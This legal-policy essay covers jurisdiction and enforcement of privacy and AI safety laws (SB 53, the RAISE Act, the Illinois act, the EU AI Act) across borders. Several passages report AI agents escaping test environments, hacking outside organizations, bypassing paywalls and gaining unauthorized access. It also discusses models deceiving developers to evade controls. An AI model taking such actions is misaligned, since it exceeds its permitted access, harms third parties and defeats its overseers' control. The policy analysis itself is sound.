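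The Brazilian case also shows what a required local representative can do. The GDPR requires many foreign companies to appoint one in the EU, and the AI Act requires the same of foreign developers of general-purpose models. The Dutch regulator counted Clearview's failure to appoint one as a separate violation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. But a fine for that violation is as hard to collect as any other. Even when a company appoints a representative, the regulator may gain little more than a local address. The English High Court decided in 2021 that a GDPR representative is not liable for the foreign company's violations.

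Apple and Google have offices and revenue in most countries, so regulators can conveniently apply pressure through their app stores. DeepSeek's chatbot disappeared from South Korean app stores in February 2025 after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and returned in April once the company had changed its practices. The EU may take a similar approach to AI apps that create fake nude pictures, which it banned from December 2026. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach users through their platforms.

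Cutting off payments can be just as effective. In 2006 Congress barred online gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal bets and told regulators to make banks and card companies block those payments. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that earned most of its revenue from Americans, stopped taking their bets as soon as the president signed the law. Ofcom can ask a court for orders against payment and advertising companies. No regulator seems to have forced a payment or hosting company to drop an AI company yet.

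Regulators often find it easiest to act against a company's business customers. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organizations could expect "hefty fines" if they bought the service (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Such penalties can keep Clearview from selling in Europe but don't stop it from collecting images of Europeans' faces for customers elsewhere. The Atlanta company is more exposed because its customers are restaurants with fixed addresses in the places where it wants to do business.

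Finally, authorities can pursue a company's managers, who may travel to a country where the company has no assets. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. Prosecutors were investigating whether he was complicit in crimes that people committed through the service. The next month, Telegram announced that it would give authorities suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests. No European authority is known to have arrested or fined a Clearview manager.

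### A company with revenue to lose and one without

Meta earns billions in Europe and has its European headquarters in Dublin, while Clearview earns nothing in Europe. Neither has paid much of what European regulators have demanded, but for different reasons.

Ireland's privacy regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on companies, many of them on Meta, and has collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is an even smaller share than Ofcom has collected. But Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies can spend years on appeals first. If Meta loses its appeals, the Irish state can collect the fines because Meta has offices and bank accounts in Dublin.

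Meta therefore argues about what the law requires. It has gone to court in Britain over how Ofcom calculates maximum fines from worldwide revenue, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. Meta, X and TikTok also challenged Ofcom's demands for data about content moderation, and lost. Moving its servers or even its headquarters would not help Meta much, because it would still have to give up its European revenue to escape enforcement.

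Clearview has no European revenue to lose, so the limits on enforcement matter far more to it than the reach of the GDPR. The regulators' best remaining threat is to act against its managers, and the strength of that threat depends on where the managers travel.

Clearview has taken the law much more seriously in the United States. Illinois residents sued it under the state's biometric privacy law, and in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them and other Americans in the case a claim to 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. European regulators had fined Clearview nearly twice that amount and collected nothing. The plaintiffs could have enforced a judgment from an Illinois court in any state where Clearview kept its money.

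## Applying the steps to AI safety laws

AI safety laws apply earlier than recording laws, which usually come up after a company has done something to an identifiable person. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to tell the state about serious incidents. A developer that publishes nothing breaks the law even if its models never hurt anyone, so there may be no one in the position of Mark Levy, who sued over his taped calls.

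State attorneys general enforce these laws, so the judge has no second state's law to weigh and most of the method in *Kearney* does not apply. The case then depends on whether the statute covers a developer with these particular connections to the state, and whether the Constitution allows that coverage.

Interest analysis applies again when someone harmed by a model sues. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists recent incidents in which AI agents, acting without human control, tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, and bypassed a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data. A company can't use geoblocking, which works for chatbots, to keep an escaped agent out of a jurisdiction.

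Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in San Francisco and damages a business's computers in Atlanta. If the business sued the developer in Georgia, the court would normally apply Georgia's law, because the injury occurred there. A California court would instead compare the states' interests. If the developer had moved to a state that limits AI companies' liability, it could ask the court to apply that state's law, as Harrah's asked for Nevada's in *Bernhard*.

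Harrah's lost partly because it could insure against the extra liability, which AI developers may be unable to do. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The lenient state could argue that a stricter law might bankrupt its developer. The victim could answer that harm on such a scale is the best reason to apply the stricter law. The victim's answer seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided a case like this.

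### Whom the three state laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates' revenue counts, so a corporate group can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary in another state. The Atlanta company has used far less computing than the threshold, so none of the three laws covers it.

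The similarity between the California and New York laws is deliberate. Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). In March 2026, New York rewrote its law to follow California's closely, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But the two legislatures dealt with territory differently.

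| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Required connection to the state | None in the text | The developer must have developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in New York | The same, but only for registration |
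| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), has no clause on territory, so a court would start from the presumption against extraterritorial application.

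Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause. It probably helps somewhat, though nearly every commercial model has customers in New York.

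The Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the hardest to interpret. It includes the phrase "in whole or in part in this State" in its section on registration but not in those on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Courts often treat such a difference as intentional, so the attorney general could argue that the other duties need no connection to Illinois. A developer could argue that they do, because Illinois courts also presume that the state's statutes don't apply outside it. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court limited the state's consumer fraud law to transactions that occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. A developer in San Francisco could apply the same reasoning to its safety framework, which it writes almost entirely in California.

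### Moving the headquarters out of state

Suppose a large developer moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin and keeps its customers everywhere. The move does not change its obligations in New York, because the RAISE Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and the developer still does that for New Yorkers. It must also register in Illinois for the same reason.

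In California, the developer's best objection would be that it now writes its safety documents in Texas and that nothing in SB 53 extends the law there. This objection is not very strong, because the act defines the developers it covers by computing power and revenue, not by location. Some duties also require sending a document to the California Office of Emergency Services, and a failure to send it arguably happens where the office should have received it. The legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally. A constitutional objection would be even weaker while the developer sells the model to Californians, because publishing a document once for the whole country costs little.

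The developer might gain more by moving its safety staff. SB 53 protects employees who assess serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, but the protection is in California's Labor Code, which generally covers people who work in California. A safety researcher in Austin might not have it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois does protect such employees, but someone in Texas would face the same argument that the law covers only people who work in the state that passed it.

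Moving could also make a penalty slightly harder to collect, because these penalties go to the state, as the one in *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* did. That would hardly matter to a developer with paying customers in the state.

### Training abroad

Next, suppose the developer trains its model in Norway and sells access to Americans. By their wording, all three laws still apply. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, wherever the computers were. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so deployment there is enough.

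The same wording would cover a Chinese developer with enough revenue and computing power that offered its model to New Yorkers, but collecting a penalty from that developer would be harder. The penalty for failing to register might not deter even a developer that New York can collect from. It is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the developer's unpaid share of the office's costs.

The better objection to these laws concerns conduct inside the foreign data center. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and in all three states the attorney general can seek penalties if a developer doesn't follow its own framework. California could therefore penalize a developer for lax security in Norway. The developer would say that California is regulating a Norwegian data center, and the state could answer that it is enforcing the company's public promise,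 much as it could sue over a false advertisement for a product made elsewhere. That answer is good if Californians can use the model, but weaker if they never could.

Thomas Farlow, a law student at Vanderbilt, objected more broadly to state AI laws in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, arguing that developers could face inconsistent duties in markets too large to leave or impossible to geoblock. He relied on *Healy* without discussing the Supreme Court's narrower reading of it in *Pork Producers*. The inconsistency is also small so far. A developer that reports an incident to all three states within 72 hours meets every general deadline, although each law requires it to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

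### A powerful model used only inside the company

A developer can also avoid the duty to publish a transparency report by using its best model only internally, for research or to write code. The duty begins when a developer deploys a model, and neither internal use nor giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation counts as deployment.

In all three states, a large developer's framework must still cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents involving unreleased models too.

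Under its territorial clause, New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply to a model that the developer builds in California, runs in Texas and makes available to nobody in New York. But the act covers a model that operates even "in part" in New York, so a few engineers working with it in a Manhattan office could bring it under the act. To avoid that, the developer would have to keep its New York staff away from its best model, which is possible but inconvenient.

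The text of SB 53 has no such gap, because it covers all of a large developer's frontier models. But an Austin company would have its strongest objection if it never brought a model into California, because the state would be demanding reports about work done in Texas on a product that no Californian had bought or used. The law would then look less like Proposition 12 and more like Minnesota's attempt to regulate drug sales between outsiders. California's best reply is that an escaped agent can do harm anywhere. The complaint alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute separately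 recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

However, the state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the July escape. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Agents that break out of a test and hack a company would count only if they had also deceived their developer in this way. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules that found no duty to report near misses in either.

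### Internal use and testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's coverage generally depends on what a company puts on the European market, so the Act covers models kept inside a company less easily than SB 53 does. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still used for research, development or prototyping before release.

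In 2026 the European Commission began to test how far these exemptions go. Its AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

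Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Much depends on whether each model was already on sale in Europe. If it was, the company has duties that continue after release, and for the most powerful models these include managing risks that come from development. The company could hardly avoid these duties by calling a particular run a test.

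If the model was unreleased, the companies have a good argument that they are exempt. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and that the agents attacked real organizations. But the act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission might do better to argue that the company's released models came from the same development process and that its safety measures for them were inadequate.

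Routine internal use is different from testing. Under the act's Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for a chatbot it sells in France might not meet these conditions. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This helps the Commission argue that the duties cover internal use of those models, although a recital can't override the act's articles.

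No formal investigation had begun by December 6, 2026. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and investigations could open as early as that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed a complaint in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting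 AI systems improve themselves. By November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Before any question of territory arises, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. The companies may also argue that the legislature considered frontier AI in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than impose a ban. SB 53 weakens that argument because its duties are expressly in addition to those under other laws.

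California's courts clearly have power over the four defendants headquartered in the state. SpaceX is headquartered in Texas, so the plaintiffs may have to show that its AI business has a sufficient connection with California.

The statute's reach is a harder question. In *Sullivan v. Oracle*, the California Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law did not cover unpaid overtime for work that nonresident instructors had done in other states, even though Oracle was a California company and had decided there not to pay them. A developer's engineers may work in San Francisco while its computers train the model in Texas, so the nonprofits would have to show that the unlawful conduct happens in California. They have a better case than Oracle's instructors, because much of what they object to is the design and direction of the training, which the engineers do in California.

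If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to decide where the order applied. If it covered only work in California, developers would have a strong incentive to move engineers to Seattle or London. The judge could prevent this by covering the companies' work everywhere, since a court can in principle order a company under its power to stop doing something elsewhere. But then one California judge would be deciding whether development may continue in Texas. The companies would cite *BMW v. Gore* and the commerce clause, and they could point to a much heavier burden than a short recording notice. Developers outside the lawsuit, including Chinese ones, could continue under either order.

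### Whether strict rules drive developers away or spread

There is little evidence that regulation makes technology companies relocate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* even argues that investment flows toward regulated markets, citing a review of research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The review is useful evidence, but it may apply less to AI companies because factories are harder to move than rented computing.

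*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also argues that speed gained by dropping safety rules soon loses its value, because competitors catch up. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Such rapid catch-up limits what a strict state can achieve alone. If similar models soon appear elsewhere, its residents will face much the same risks from developers it doesn't regulate.

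Others predict that strict rules will spread instead, because companies find it simpler to follow one large market's rules everywhere. Many companies did this with the GDPR, partly because they had to rebuild how they stored and handled data. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether companies will do the same with AI rules. Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules are easier to follow separately in each market, since a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so companies that have signed the code will follow it worldwide rather than customize models for each market.

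Each may be right about a different kind of rule. A company can produce an EU-style risk report for European customers at little cost and without changing anything in Texas, but a requirement to train a model differently affects everyone who uses it. For this reason, Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, but thinks the EU could shape them only if it specified its requirements early enough.

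American state laws have spread mainly because legislatures copied one another. Illinois's audits may have effects where its legislature has no authority, because a developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, on its website, where people outside the state can read it.

None of this evidence predicts well whether developers would relocate under a much stricter rule. A developer would be foolish to leave California to avoid publishing a document, but moving might be worthwhile if a court ordered it to stop building its next model.

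### Proposals to close the gaps

Under mutual recognition, one state or country accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. The three state laws allow a limited version, which covers federal rules but not those of other states. California and New York may accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own. In Illinois, compliance with suitable federal rules can satisfy the whole act, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

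Recognition between the states would save developers little work, because they can already send nearly the same report three times. It may also lead developers to choose the weakest system that others recognize, much as technology companies chose Ireland for privacy. Illinois's condition on audits sensibly guards against this. Recognition between the United States and the EU would be harder, since SB 53's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct equivalents in EU law, according to the comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite.

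Common minimum standards would do more to limit arbitrage. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A developer that moved to one of these countries would still have to follow the rules of the places where it sold its models, but it might not have to get a model evaluated if it used that model only internally.

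The paper argues that countries can close gaps like this domestically, without waiting for an international agreement. This seems right, and they should act before a developer arrives, because a government competing for a new data center has a reason to keep its rules weak.

A treaty could in principle cover developers everywhere, but one is unlikely to. Eleven nonmember states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, but none was African or South Asian. Leicht (2026), as summarized by Schwab and colleagues, argues that international agreements cannot bind a United States government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, expect meaningful coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis.

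Congress could do more than any state about internal models, because it can regulate American developers anywhere in the country, and abroad if the law clearly says so. It has not passed such a law. New York could close much of its own gap by applying the RAISE Act to every frontier model of a developer that does business in the state, not only to models present there. The act would then cover a model that such a developer builds in California and runs in Texas, but New York would give up some of the constitutional protection that MultiState saw in the current wording.
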